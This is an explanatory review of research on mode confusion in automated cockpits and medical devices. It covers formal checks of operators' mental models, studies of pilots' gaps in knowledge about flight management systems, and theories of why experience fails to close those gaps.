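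| New altitude set | What the autopilot does | Prediction from the common cases | Prediction from the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,800 feet | Climbs and levels off | Correct | Correct |
| 8,000 feet | Descends and levels off | Correct | Wrong: climbs without limit |
| 6,000 feet | Climbs without limit | Wrong: descends and levels off | Correct |

No compromise between the two pictures would work either. If two aircraft climb to 9,000 feet at different rates, the faster one might enter capture mode at 7,000 feet and the slower one at 8,200. At 8,500 feet, both pilots would see capture mode, a target of 9,000 and the same altimeter reading. If both then change the target to 8,000, the faster aircraft would descend and level off, while the slower one would climb without limit. Any picture based only on those readings would lead both pilots to the same prediction, which would be wrong for one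 of them. Rushby concluded that the design was flawed.

Rushby suggested a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever the aircraft is going to level off. With the light, a pilot needs the fourth state but can forget the altitude at which capture started. Degani and Heymann also preferred this sort of indicator, because a display of the capture-start altitude would leave pilots to make the comparison in their heads. Rushby's more radical option was to change the autopilot so that setting a new altitude during capture switches it to level change, which always flies to the set altitude. The pilots' ordinary belief about capture would then be true. The crew in the 1989 incident had instead proposed that the autopilot should never climb above the last assigned altitude in such a case. Rushby thought this would prevent the overshoot but would still not let pilots predict the aircraft's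 behaviour from a simple model.

### Computing the smallest correct picture

Checking pictures one at a time can be slow, and a picture that passes may still contain more than the operator needs. Heymann and Degani therefore developed a procedure that starts from the full description of the machine and merges states until no more merging is safe.

The designer first decides what the operator must always be able to tell apart. For the transmission, this is low, medium and high gear. The designer can then merge two states within the same gear only if no sequence of later events could lead from them to different gears. If such a sequence exists, a driver who cannot tell the two states apart will not know which gear is engaged after it occurs.

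The procedure tests every pair of states in rounds. In the first round it rejects any pair from which one event leads to different gears. In each later round it also rejects any pair from which some event leads to a pair that it has already rejected, and it stops when a round produces no new rejections. Here is what happens to the three torque levels of low gear:

- Levels 1 and 3 cannot merge, because pushing the lever up leads to medium from level 1 and to high from level 3. Levels 2 and 3 cannot merge for the same reason.
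- Levels 1 and 2 survive the first round, because the lever leads to medium from both. But an automatic upshift takes them to levels 2 and 3, which cannot merge, so levels 1 and 2 cannot merge either.

The two levels of medium can merge, as can the three levels of high, so the smallest correct picture has five states instead of the machine's eight. The picture most people would draw, with one state for each gear, is too small, and so was the manual's, which split low gear into two states. A driver who cares only about the gear still has to follow every torque level in low, but only because the lever has a different effect at level 3. If pushing the lever up from low always engaged medium, three states would be enough.

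After merging the states, the procedure drops from the display any event that never changes the state in the smaller picture. It also groups events that always have the same effect, so that one indication can represent all of them. Neither step simplifies the transmission's picture. For an invented machine with 9 states and 25 transitions, the whole procedure gives a picture with 5 states and 16 transitions.

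Some machines have more than one smallest correct picture, and the designer must choose among them on other grounds. Heymann and Degani acknowledge that the results "are not necessarily intuitive". In the picture of the invented machine, one of the original states belongs to two of the merged groups, so the operator's version is not divided the way the machine is. The procedure measures size by counting states and events, but a slightly larger picture whose parts mean something to the operator may be easier to learn. Nobody in this line of work seems to have compared people taught a computed picture with people who learned from an ordinary manual.

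Other researchers have changed where the procedure begins. Bolton and colleagues report that Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur automated the reduction without asking the designer to group the states first. Heymann and Degani begin with the machine, but Judith Crow and colleagues proposed beginning with a model of what pilots believe, drawn from their answers to questionnaires, and refining or simplifying it until it was the smallest safe model.

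### Limits of the method

All of these procedures need a complete and accurate description of the machine. Degani and colleagues assume that an analyst can model its behaviour formally, that it always responds the same way to the same action in the same state, and that the operator's tasks are formally specified. To describe a few vertical modes of one autopilot, they needed many sessions in a flight simulator and help from a manufacturer's engineers. An airline that only buys the aircraft would struggle to repeat this, and the method cannot be applied to a system with no finite list of states, such as an AI assistant.

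Larger systems are also harder to check, because each new element multiplies the number of combinations that a model checker must search. Bolton and colleagues describe the systems that researchers have compared with mental models as fairly simple or heavily abstracted, and they say that techniques for handling continuous quantities, such as speed, are limited to about half a dozen variables. Rushby could reduce altitude to eleven levels because only the order of a few altitudes mattered. An analyst who simplifies the wrong thing may miss real problems or find ones that the machine does not have.

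Operators can also misuse a correct picture. Rushby wrote that his method does not address an operator's difficulty in recalling the right model or excessive demands on attention. A picture can pass every check and still be too complicated to apply in the few seconds after a controller changes an instruction. Real mental models are also less orderly than lists of states. Bolton and colleagues cite the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that they are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in the head.

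Denis Javaux tried to account for forgetting. He began with a correct model of everything an operator needed to know about an autopilot, then let the parts that are seldom used decay, based on a theory of how people learn without trying. The degraded model led to mode confusion in rare conditions.

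## What do experienced professionals turn out not to know?

Javaux calculated what an operator might forget, whereas Sarter and Woods studied what working pilots knew about the flight management system, beginning with a 1992 survey. They sent it to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. The respondents had flown about 7,700 hours on average, including 944 on the 737-300.

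The questionnaire included two statements from Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews. About two thirds of the pilots agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Forty-five percent agreed that there were still modes and features they did not understand, 39 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral.

Sarter and Woods thought these ratings basically replicated Wiener's. That is true for surprises, which about 55 percent of his pilots with more than a year on the 757 also reported. But only about 20 percent of those pilots said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 45 percent of the 737 pilots. The difference may come from the aircraft, the airlines or the people who chose to answer. About 85 percent of the 737 pilots did not reply, and those who had run into trouble had more to write about, so 45 percent is a poor estimate for the whole airline.

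The researchers were more interested in the pilots' descriptions than in the ratings. They asked each pilot to describe every surprise they could remember and any modes they did not understand. They sorted the answers by subject and left out anything that only one pilot mentioned.

| Subject of the problem | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation, including how to leave the approach mode | 63 |
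| Entering data at the keyboard | 54 |
| Uncommanded mode changes | 28 |
| Rarely used modes and features | 14 |
| Odd or abrupt commands from the flight director | 11 |
| Which target values are active | 10 |
| Too many methods for one task | 10 |
| Entries that do not carry over between the computer's pages | 9 |
| Effects of partial failures | 3 |

In 25 of the vertical navigation reports, pilots said that they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, and so could not always anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Entries that do not carry over from one page to another also caused surprises. A pilot who slows down during the cruise enters the new speed on the cruise page, but the descent page keeps its old value. If the old speed is higher, the aircraft accelerates at the top of descent, when the pilot expects it to slow down.

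These counts don't measure how often each problem occurs or how dangerous it is. And pilots can report only the surprises they have encountered, so partial failures may come last simply because they are rare.

Ratings also have a weakness, because they may not change as pilots gain experience with automation. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation* repeated 15 questions from Wiener's survey ten years later, with 562 Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a major American airline. The pattern of answers had hardly changed, although these pilots were more used to automated aircraft. In interviews at another airline, pilots about to learn to fly the Airbus A320 voiced the same concerns whether or not they had flown an automated aircraft before.

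The researchers used these interviews to try to work out which survey questions would produce one cluster of opinion and which would split pilots into two camps. They were right about nine of the ten questions they attempted, which is less impressive because they already had the survey answers. The interviews themselves are more persuasive. Pilots who have never flown an automated aircraft cannot be speaking from experience of one, so some of what pilots say about automation must come from beliefs common among pilots. Pride may have the opposite effect, because it is uncomfortable to admit not understanding a mode. The researchers advised watching pilots to learn how they use automation.

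### An hour in the simulator

Sarter and Woods built a simulated flight around the problems from the questionnaire and others they had seen while observing pilots in training. The flight went from Los Angeles to San Francisco and lasted about an hour. Each pilot flew with an instructor, who played both the second pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer sat behind them and recorded what the pilot did on a sheet that listed the ways each event could unfold. When there was no time to stage an event in the simulator, the researchers waited for a quiet moment and asked the pilot what he or she would do.

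The 14 experienced pilots had flown an average of 8,471 hours, 1,011 of them in glass cockpits. The six newly trained pilots had not yet flown a glass cockpit on regular routes.

Fewer than 6 of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine work of changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. In seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots made at least one mistake.

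The best known of these tasks is the aborted takeoff. Shortly before takeoff, pilots had to say how they would abort it at about 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle will push the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the twenty pilots described only the usual procedure and did not mention the autothrottle.

The researchers then asked those 16 whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle. Three realised that they had missed a step. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". The other 11 did not see the need even after the hint. Of the four pilots who had disconnected the autothrottle straight away, one believed it was standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. So only three of the twenty gave the right answer unprompted and for the right reason.

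No pilot abandoned a takeoff in this test, and some objected afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to keep hold of them. Spoken answers cannot settle the question, since a pilot whose hand was still on the levers might feel them move and react with most of the runway still ahead. The answers are much better evidence of what pilots knew about the autothrottle than of how many would have failed to stop.

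Another question tested whether pilots could name in advance the two labels that the mode display shows during the takeoff roll. The first appears while the autothrottle is moving the levers to takeoff thrust, and the second appears from 64 knots, when the pilot can override the autothrottle. Five pilots named both labels, twelve named only one, and three named neither, although the experienced pilots must have seen these labels on hundreds of takeoffs.

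The researchers also asked when the go-around mode, which takes the aircraft into a climb after an abandoned landing, becomes available. It does so below 2,000 feet if the autothrottle is armed. Five pilots knew the height, and eight knew only that it depended on height. Three thought the mode became available as soon as the aircraft captured the glideslope, the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Four had no idea.

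### Breaking off an approach

Once the aircraft was on both radio beams, the researchers asked how the pilot would leave the approach mode if a controller ordered a new heading and altitude. Three pilots knew all three ways to do this, three knew two, and seven knew none.

The remaining seven named at least one method that worked and at least one that did not. Most of them held several mistaken beliefs at once:

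- six thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode;
- five expected to get out by choosing another vertical mode, such as altitude hold;
- five would have turned off either the autopilot or the flight directors, when the system required both;
- four would have chosen another lateral mode, such as one that turns the aircraft to a heading.

The crew in the questionnaire who could not obey an order to level off and turn had tried altitude hold and a new heading, so these mistakes also happen in the air. A pilot who knows one good method and two bad ones may try both bad ones first, which could be dangerous if another aircraft is close. Sarter and Woods write in their discussion that 14 pilots suggested a method that would not work, but their detailed results show that seven did and another seven had no method to offer.

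In the simulator, the glideslope signal failed at about 3,000 feet, and its indication and the flight director bars disappeared from the main display. The only warning flag was on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the main display. Nobody timed them, but an aircraft on a normal approach descends from 3,000 feet to the ground in about four minutes.

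The researchers then asked what the aircraft would do without the signal. They report that 54 percent of pilots gave the right answer for a failure at that height and 15 percent for a failure below 1,500 feet, while 23 percent could answer neither question. These percentages do not match whole numbers of pilots out of 20, but they do match 7, 2 and 3 out of 13. Seven answers therefore seem to be missing, and the paper does not explain why.

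Pilots also had trouble with the vertical navigation mode that they used on ordinary flights. It can fly a path descent, which follows a calculated path, or a speed descent, which gives priority to speed. Nine pilots knew how the system keeps to the target speed in a path descent, and eight knew how it does so in a speed descent. Twelve could say where a path descent ends, and nine could say where a speed descent ends.

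Sarter and Woods chose questions on topics where earlier pilots had struggled, which suited their aim of finding out what kinds of gaps existed. Their results, including the 80 percent failure rate on the takeoff question, therefore cannot be used to calculate how much of the system a typical pilot knows. The study also included only 20 pilots, all volunteers connected with one airline.

The pilots were under less pressure than on a real flight, because the instructor told them not to hurry and the hypothetical questions came when they had little else to do. A pilot who could not work out how to leave the approach mode under these conditions would be unlikely to do better with a controller urgently warning about traffic.

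### Explaining a surprise on paper

The questionnaire and the simulated flight came from the same two researchers, so a test by other researchers is useful. More than 20 years later, Mauro and colleagues asked different pilots to explain automation surprises in writing, giving as many explanations of each event as they could think of. Of the 202 pilots who took part, 178 returned usable questionnaires. Their questionnaire had two versions. All 178 pilots explained the takeoff event described below, and 89 explained each of the other four.

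The researchers accepted any explanation that gave a plausible cause, even if the pilot did not say how the cause led to the aircraft's behaviour. The table shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations of each event and how many gave no acceptable ones. The rest gave both acceptable and unacceptable explanations.

| Event | Only acceptable explanations | No acceptable explanation |
|---|---|---|
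| The aircraft flies through the radio beam marking the runway's centreline | 83% | 9% |
| The aircraft keeps climbing after the pilot sets a lower altitude during capture | 49% | 42% |
| After takeoff, the aircraft does not turn to the heading the pilot has selected | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft does not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% | 58% |
| The aircraft misses altitude restrictions in a correctly programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

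The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but in the results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.

In the takeoff event, the pilot faces a hill beyond a short runway, sets a heading 10 degrees to one side and engages the autopilot as soon as the aircraft is airborne. The aircraft climbs straight ahead because the automatic system does not allow the turn below a certain height, which most aircraft neither display nor let the pilot change. A pilot flying by hand could turn without waiting. Half the pilots in the sample did not consistently explain why the aircraft kept going straight, even though this happens just after takeoff with high ground ahead.

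Mauro and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to the growing complexity of the automation. The last two events depend on how the computer stores the programmed route and calculates the descent, most of which pilots cannot see. However, five events are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers themselves ranked them by complexity. The programmed descent may also have been hard to explain because participants were told only that the pilot had programmed it properly and that the aircraft had failed to meet the restrictions.

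Some of the low scores may understate what pilots could do in flight. The researchers did not accept answers that said how to fix the problem but not what had caused it. They also counted blank answers as wrong, even though the instructions warned that some events might not apply to the pilot's aircraft. In flight, however, pilots have to find the explanation while the aircraft is climbing away from its assigned altitude, and nobody tells them beforehand that the equipment is working as designed.

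### Physicians and their devices

Anaesthetists had similar trouble with much smaller machines. During heart surgery they use infusion controllers, up to six per patient, to give drugs that raise or lower blood pressure. The controller that Cook, Woods and others studied had three buttons and a small screen. The user entered a target in drops per minute, and the device counted the drops falling through a chamber and adjusted the flow to match.

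Woods and colleagues describe one of the incidents that led to the studies. A patient's blood pressure rose at the start of a bypass operation, and a physician started a controller to deliver a drug that lowers it. An alarm sounded. Someone found a closed valve in the tubing and opened it, and the physician restarted the device. The alarm sounded again with the same message, which seemed to mean that no drug was flowing. The patient's blood pressure was already falling, so the physician switched the controller off.

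In fact the drug was pouring into the patient. A mistake in assembling the equipment had left the tubing open, and the liquid ran through in a continuous stream, so the sensor detected no separate drops. Switching the controller off cut its power but did not close the tube. The patient's systolic pressure fell from above 160 to below 60. Because the controller was off, the team looked for other causes while they brought the pressure back up with other drugs. They later found the bag of drug empty. The patient came to no lasting harm.

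The physicians in this case were fairly experienced with the controller, and they may have known that "off" left the tube open but not thought of it at the time. Woods and colleagues think they might have considered the possibility if the patient had not been in danger. The follow-up studies give clearer evidence of ignorance. Users did not know, for example, that the controller overshot its target at slow rates or that its control became erratic while staff were moving a patient. The summary does not say how many users the researchers questioned, so it does not show how common these gaps were. Problems were not limited to this model. *Lost in menuspace* (Nunnally, Nemeth and colleagues, 2004) noted that incident reports to the US Food and Drug Administration implicated the programming of infusion pumps as a significant factor in harm to patients.

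In *Evaluating the Human Engineering of Microprocessor-Controlled Operating Room Devices*, Cook, Potter and colleagues (1991) examined a heated humidifier, which warms and moistens the gas a patient breathes during an operation. It has two modes. In warm-up mode, which lasts seven to ten minutes, a low-temperature alarm means the gas is warming too slowly. In normal mode, the same message means the gas is cooler than the set temperature. The device returns to warm-up mode whenever the user changes a setting, and nothing on it shows which mode it is in. The two alarms need different resets, and after some alarms the heating stays off until the user performs the correct reset.

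Woods interviewed five physicians who had been using the humidifier in the operating room for one to two months and had attended the manufacturer's introduction. None knew that it had two modes or how to reset it. One knew that the humidity was adjustable. All five dealt with alarms by switching the device off, or off and on again. When the researchers later watched it in use over an extended period, they saw people touch only the power switch.

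One physician called the humidifier "a very simple device to figure out", but another had wrongly concluded that it monitored the patient's breathing. At the end of an operation, when patients start to breathe for themselves, the flow of gas drops suddenly and sets off the low-temperature alarm. The alarm therefore did tend to sound when breathing changed, and more operations would only have reinforced the mistake.

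The sample was only five people, four of them still in training, and they answered from memory without the device in front of them. But the later observations agree with what they said. The humidifier had only a few buttons, so knowledge gaps like these can clearly occur with devices much simpler than a flight management system. The gaps usually didn't matter, because switching the power off and on worked well enough on most days.

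### What experience changed

Pilots learned the basics of the flight management system quickly. Before their experiment, Sarter and Woods watched ten crews of experienced pilots train for the 737-300 in 15 three-hour sessions. In the early sessions, the pilots struggled to enter data in the right format or find the right page. By the later sessions these problems had nearly disappeared, and the pilots' mistakes and questions were about engaging and leaving modes, keeping track of uncommanded changes, picturing the descent the system had calculated, and choosing between methods.

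Part of this shift may have come from the sessions, which grew harder and began to include equipment failures. Only four of the ten crews were observed more than once, so some of the people also changed between the early and late sessions. But in the questionnaire, pilots with years on regular routes described the same problems that appeared in the late sessions. Some trainees could recite what the autothrottle does during a takeoff but could not work out what that meant for stopping. Psychologists call this inert knowledge.

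Six of the crews paired a pilot who had flown a glass cockpit before with one who had not. The newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the training, while the other pilot had to wait to explore how to manage the automation. Both may have left with gaps that a better-matched partner would have helped them fill.

The simulated flight shows what pilots learned after training. The table gives the number of pilots in each group who had the difficulty.

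| Difficulty | 14 experienced pilots | 6 newly trained pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Using lateral navigation to fly outwards from a beacon | 7 | 6 |
| Saying what happens if the chosen rate of climb is too high | 5 | 6 |
| Programming a descent to avoid other traffic | 0 | 5 |
| Entering a target but forgetting, at least once, to engage a mode | 2 | 5 |
| Selecting the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude | 5 | 3 |

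Experience clearly helped with the first four, even allowing for the small number of newly trained pilots, but it helped much less, if at all, with the last. Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups in only three tasks, the first three in the table. Experience can have helped little in the aborted takeoff, which was not one of the three. Sixteen pilots left out the autothrottle, and only six of the twenty were newly trained, so at least ten of the 14 experienced pilots must have left it out. By the same reasoning, at least eight of the 14 either knew no way to leave the approach mode or believed in one that did not work.

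The questionnaire gives a more favorable impression of what experienced pilots know. Of the 104 pilots who had flown no other glass cockpit before the 737-300, 54 percent agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 11 percent of the 19 who had. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the 737-300, 28 percent disagreed with that statement, compared with 67 percent of those with more.

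If those ratings reflected knowledge, the most experienced pilots should have been much better at explaining the automation. Mauro and colleagues had a good sample for checking this, since their pilots had between 205 and 20,500 flying hours. Captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and first officers 2,080. Neither rank, years of flying, total or recent flying hours, nor the source of automation training predicted how well a pilot explained the events. More time in automated aircraft was weakly associated with worse explanations, but the association was not statistically significant.

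Nearly all of these pilots had already spent most of their careers in automated aircraft, so the study compares pilots who have a lot of experience with pilots who have even more. It cannot rule out large gains in the first few hundred hours, when the simulated flight suggests they occur. Pilots who thought the flight management system was predictable did give better explanations, but the study could not show whether understanding the system had made it seem predictable or something else had caused both.

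The pilots also rated their own knowledge of aircraft automation. Most chose "moderate" or "large", and only eight chose "small" or "very small".

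## Why does experience not close the gaps?

To correct a mistaken belief about a machine, an operator has to encounter a situation where the machine behaves differently than expected, notice the difference, find out why, and remember the answer. A pilot can fly for years without completing all of these steps.

### Methods that are good enough

Pilots need only one or two ways of changing altitude on most flights, and even experienced pilots stay skilled in only some of the automation's modes. Sarter and Woods cited studies that found the same habit among people using text editors and operating-room equipment.

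Pilots who work around parts of the system can keep mistaken beliefs about them. Six pilots in the simulated flight thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the approach mode, and they would not find out otherwise until they tried it. Pilots who get into trouble at the keyboard often "escape" to the simpler modes on the mode control panel, which solves the problem before they have found out what went wrong. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots who can work around what they do not understand have less and less reason to learn it.

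The researchers inferred that pilots' choice of methods shrinks over the years, but none of these studies followed pilots over time to observe it. In one of their own results, pilots with airline experience varied their methods more than newly trained pilots did, using the panel near the ground and the keyboard at high altitude. It seems more likely that a pilot's set of methods grows until it covers ordinary flying and then stops growing.

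### Situations that rarely come up

Rare situations would expose many of the remaining gaps. The experienced pilots in the simulated flight had averaged 1,011 hours in glass cockpits. If a typical flight lasts an hour and a half, that is about 670 flights. About half of the pilots with that many flights would never have experienced an event that happens once in 1,000 flights. Pilots cannot make up for this by experimenting, because some features are unsafe to try on a passenger flight.

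Practice can even strengthen a mistaken belief. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, pointed out that pilots usually train for aborted takeoffs at high speed, close to the last moment when they can still stop, which makes sense because those are the most dangerous. But above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disconnects the autothrottle. So every practice session reinforces the belief that pulling back the levers is enough, although at 40 knots it is not.

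Rarity could explain why pilots in the simulated flight did well on routine tasks and badly on unusual ones. But the unusual tasks were also harder, and the experiment could not separate the two effects. Pilots also had gaps in their knowledge of everyday events, such as the labels that appear during every automated takeoff, so they can evidently see something hundreds of times without learning it.

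### Displays that hide the cause

Javaux described a case in which the display is misleading. A 737 is climbing under vertical navigation towards a programmed altitude, but the pilot has set a lower altitude on the mode control panel. The aircraft levels off at the lower altitude, and the vertical mode label changes to "altitude hold". Vertical navigation is still engaged, but most people would conclude that altitude hold has replaced it. The only clue that vertical navigation is still engaged is a separate thrust label, which shows that the target speed comes from the flight management computer.

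Each time this happens, a pilot who reads the label literally misunderstands the system, and the flight goes on normally. Woods and Sarter found that crews mostly discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays. Crews therefore learn nothing from a misunderstanding that does not affect the flight.

Even when the aircraft does behave oddly, the pilot may not learn why. The computer does not show the calculations behind a programmed descent. A pilot who watches the aircraft miss an altitude restriction can blame the wind, a wrong entry or the software, and the next flight will probably not show which was the cause.

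Sarter and Woods argued that weak feedback, faulty mental models and rare situations make one another worse. Pilots with a faulty mental model struggle to interpret the displays, and unclear displays keep them from correcting the model. The argument is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers found poor displays and poor knowledge together in both cockpits and operating rooms, but they did not give similar operators different displays and compare what each group had learned after a year.

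### Not knowing what one does not know

Pilots who know that they do not understand a mode can ask an instructor or look it up. But some pilots told Sarter and Woods after the simulated flight that they had been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. One said, "I never knew that I did not know this," and added that the situation had never come to mind.

Calibration is the match between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. It differs from expertise, because someone who knows little about a system but knows where that knowledge stops is better calibrated than an expert who is confident about parts they misunderstand.

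Sarter and Woods concluded that experienced pilots were probably overconfident, because they had more trouble in the simulator than the surveys suggested. In the questionnaire, two thirds of the pilots with more than 1,200 hours on the 737-300 said they understood all of its modes and features. In the simulated flight, 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff.

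The comparison is suggestive, but the two groups contained different people, and the researchers had chosen the simulator tasks because pilots found them difficult. A pilot might also honestly say that he understands every mode while not knowing one awkward rule. Sarter and Woods did not run a direct test, which would ask pilots how sure they were of each answer and then check the answers.

Mauro and colleagues asked the same pilots to rate the flight management system and to explain what the automation had done. Captains rated the system as more understandable than first officers did, with an average of 5.52 against 5.20, and as more predictable. Yet their explanations were no better. The difference in ratings is small, but it is consistent with *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, a survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots by the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins and his colleagues Holder and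 Hayward, which found that pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience of it. Experience may increase pilots' comfort more reliably than their understanding.

Pilots' impressions were of some use, because those who found the system more predictable explained its behaviour better. But in the hardest event, the missed altitude restrictions, pilots who thought the system more complex also did better. Woods and colleagues had argued that users are less likely to notice gaps in their understanding when a device looks simple. The finding about complexity fits that idea, but it appeared in only one of the five events and could be due to chance.

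### Knowledge that does not come to mind

Some pilots knew the relevant fact and still did not use it. Three of those who left out the autothrottle when describing an aborted takeoff realised their mistake as soon as the researchers mentioned it. They knew how the autothrottle behaves in a normal takeoff, but when asked about stopping, they recalled only the usual steps, which do not include it.

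This is fairly direct evidence of inert knowledge, because the same pilots failed without a hint and succeeded with one a moment later. The hint may also have helped them work out an answer they had never stored. Inert knowledge accounts for at most three of the 16 incomplete answers. The other 13 pilots did not understand the autothrottle well enough for a reminder to help.

Woods and colleagues found what may be another example in an operation on a patient with heart failure. The patient was producing a lot of urine, had received a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed fluid) and had high blood sugar. Together these signs meant that the blood vessels held too little fluid. The anaesthetist seems to have believed that they held too much, which is the usual problem in heart failure. The patient's blood pressure was high, so the anaesthetist gave drugs to lower it, and it fell much further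 than intended.

Afterwards the anaesthetist could explain how these factors were related, but during the operation the patient's low blood oxygen had also needed attention and several rounds of treatment. Woods and colleagues could not determine whether the anaesthetist's knowledge had been inert, wrong or too simple, and they noted that investigators rarely have the information to tell these apart. The case concerned a patient's body rather than a machine, but an operator who must diagnose an automated system in an emergency can also lack the time to recognise which facts matter.

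### How a rule loses its conditions

Javaux proposed a theory of which parts of a rule pilots will forget. He wrote out the 44 rules that determine when four of the 737's vertical modes arm, engage and disengage, and first scored each by the average number of checks a pilot must make to apply it. The rules for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed scored highest, and all three become complicated when the approach mode is on. Pilots in the simulated flight had struggled with these rules, but the score could not predict what kind of mistake they would make.

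Javaux therefore looked to memory for an explanation, and distinguished how often a rule operates from how often each of its conditions holds when the rule operates. If a rule rarely operates, the pilot's memory of the whole rule is weak. If one condition almost always holds, the pilot can forget it and still be right nearly every time. Javaux called this forgetting of conditions frequential simplification.

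He called another process inferential simplification. People save effort by merging similar rules into a general one, and may then apply it to a case it does not fit.

The rule for levelling off after a go-around shows both processes at work. A pilot who abandons a landing engages the go-around mode, and the aircraft climbs towards a target altitude. If two autopilots were flying the approach together, the system will switch to altitude capture near the target only if:

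- the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around mode engaged;
- the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail that keeps the aircraft in balance, is at a setting that a single autopilot can handle.

Go-arounds are rare, so pilots' memory of this rule is already weak. At most airports the target altitude is well over 1,000 feet above the aircraft, and the stabiliser is usually at an acceptable setting. Pilots can therefore forget both conditions without running into trouble. They are left believing that the aircraft will climb and then level off at its target.

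Other modes reinforce this belief. In takeoff, level change and vertical speed modes, the system switches to altitude capture as the aircraft nears its target, without these extra conditions. A pilot can reasonably conclude that any climb ends this way, including one in go-around mode. Forgetting the extra conditions and generalising from other modes lead to the same wrong answer, so neither corrects the other.

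If the pilot abandons a landing at 1,300 feet and the target is 2,000 feet, the target is only 700 feet above the aircraft, so the autopilot does not switch to altitude capture. The pilot expects the aircraft to level off at 2,000 feet, but it keeps climbing. A pilot who trusts the simplified rule may also not check the altitude. If the stabiliser setting is the problem, the warning is a steady red light at the edge of vision, when most pilots are concentrating on the main display.

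Pilots use altitude hold several times on a normal flight, but they still forget one condition for engaging it. Pressing the button engages the mode unless the aircraft has captured the glideslope. Pilots forget this exception because they seldom want altitude hold at that stage of the approach. Javaux reported seeing pilots press the button repeatedly without effect. In the simulated flight, five pilots had likewise expected that choosing another vertical mode would take them out of the approach mode.

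### How well the predictions matched

Javaux reported that his account explained "most if not all" of the difficulties known from earlier research or described by instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena. In several cases he predicted an error that nobody had mentioned, and the instructors then confirmed that they had seen it. He called these results preliminary and did not count how many predictions succeeded or failed.

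The confirmation is also not fully independent, because the predictions rested on instructors' estimates and were then judged by instructors from the same airline. Javaux used estimates because he had no records of how often each condition held in flight, and he knew that some instructors rarely flew ordinary flights. A harder test would measure the frequencies from flight data, predict errors from them, and then question pilots the researcher had not met. Javaux planned questionnaires and simulator experiments for this purpose. According to his slides, *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains* (Javaux, 2005), he went on to model the Airbus A340's whole autopilot and study how well pilots knew it.

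It is also hard to know whether a pilot has forgotten a condition or never learned it. When Javaux looked for the 44 rules in the airline's operations manual, he found it incomplete and in places wrong, and he needed a maintenance manual, interviews and simulator sessions to fill the gaps. A pilot who knew the operations manual perfectly would still have lacked some of the rules. *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions* (Javaux and Sherry, 1999) accordingly lists missing training and missing cockpit indications as causes separate from memory.

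### Simplification in medicine

Simplified beliefs also survive in fields where students spend years on theory. Woods and colleagues summarised studies by Paul Feltovich and others on how people learn difficult biomedical ideas. In these studies, medical students, and even some practising physicians, treated changing processes as fixed, closely connected processes as independent, and continuous quantities as a few separate categories. They also used a single principle to explain phenomena that involved several.

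These mistakes reinforced one another. A student's partly right ideas could combine into a large misconception that was hard to correct. Feltovich and his colleagues thought conventional teaching contributed to this. Teachers start with a simple version and plan to add complications later, but students may resist the more complicated version if the simple one seems to work.

Daily work could reinforce an operator's oversimplified beliefs. For example, the belief that altitude hold engages whenever the pilot presses the button is simpler than the full rule, but nearly every flight confirms it. This is an inference from medicine to machines, since Feltovich's group studied ideas about the body, but it agrees with Javaux's account of why pilots extend a familiar rule too far.

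Simplifying is often sensible. Woods and colleagues cited experiments in which people choosing between several options under time pressure made more correct choices with simplified methods than with thorough ones. A pilot who recalled every condition of every rule before pressing a button would be too slow. But simplifying is dangerous when pilots don't know when the short version stops working, and they rarely find that out in ordinary flying.

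### Training by recipe

Many pilots begin airline service with only a simplified understanding of the flight management system. Sarter and Woods observed that training for the system concentrated on "recipes", the sequences of inputs for particular tasks. A recipe works as long as the situation matches the one in the lesson. Each success confirms that the recipe works but doesn't show why, so a pilot can repeat it for years without understanding the system any better.

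The final examination rewarded this kind of learning. The pilots whom Sarter and Woods observed finished their course with a four-hour simulator check. Its automation tasks included entering a flight plan, building a holding pattern, setting up an approach and closing a gap in the route. Pilots in the later simulated flight did well on many of the same routine tasks, but most had trouble leaving the approach mode, which was not among the tasks listed for the check.

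A pilot can learn which keys to press to close a gap in the route without learning that a change of runway may create the gap. When Mauro and colleagues asked pilots about such a case, more than half could not explain it.

Woods and Sarter paraphrased one training manager as saying, "We are forced to rely on recipe training much more than anyone likes." Another said that pilots learned a set of basic modes on the course and the rest in airline service. Managers also wanted pilots to have more opportunities to explore the system.

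Woods and Sarter blamed commercial pressure. Airlines tried to shorten their courses or match the length of a competitor's. They tended to use better teaching methods to reach the same standard sooner rather than to raise it. Skilled crews usually recover from surprises, so airlines seldom see the effects of a shorter course. Woods and Sarter based this account on conversations with people in the industry and did not publish figures on course length or spending.

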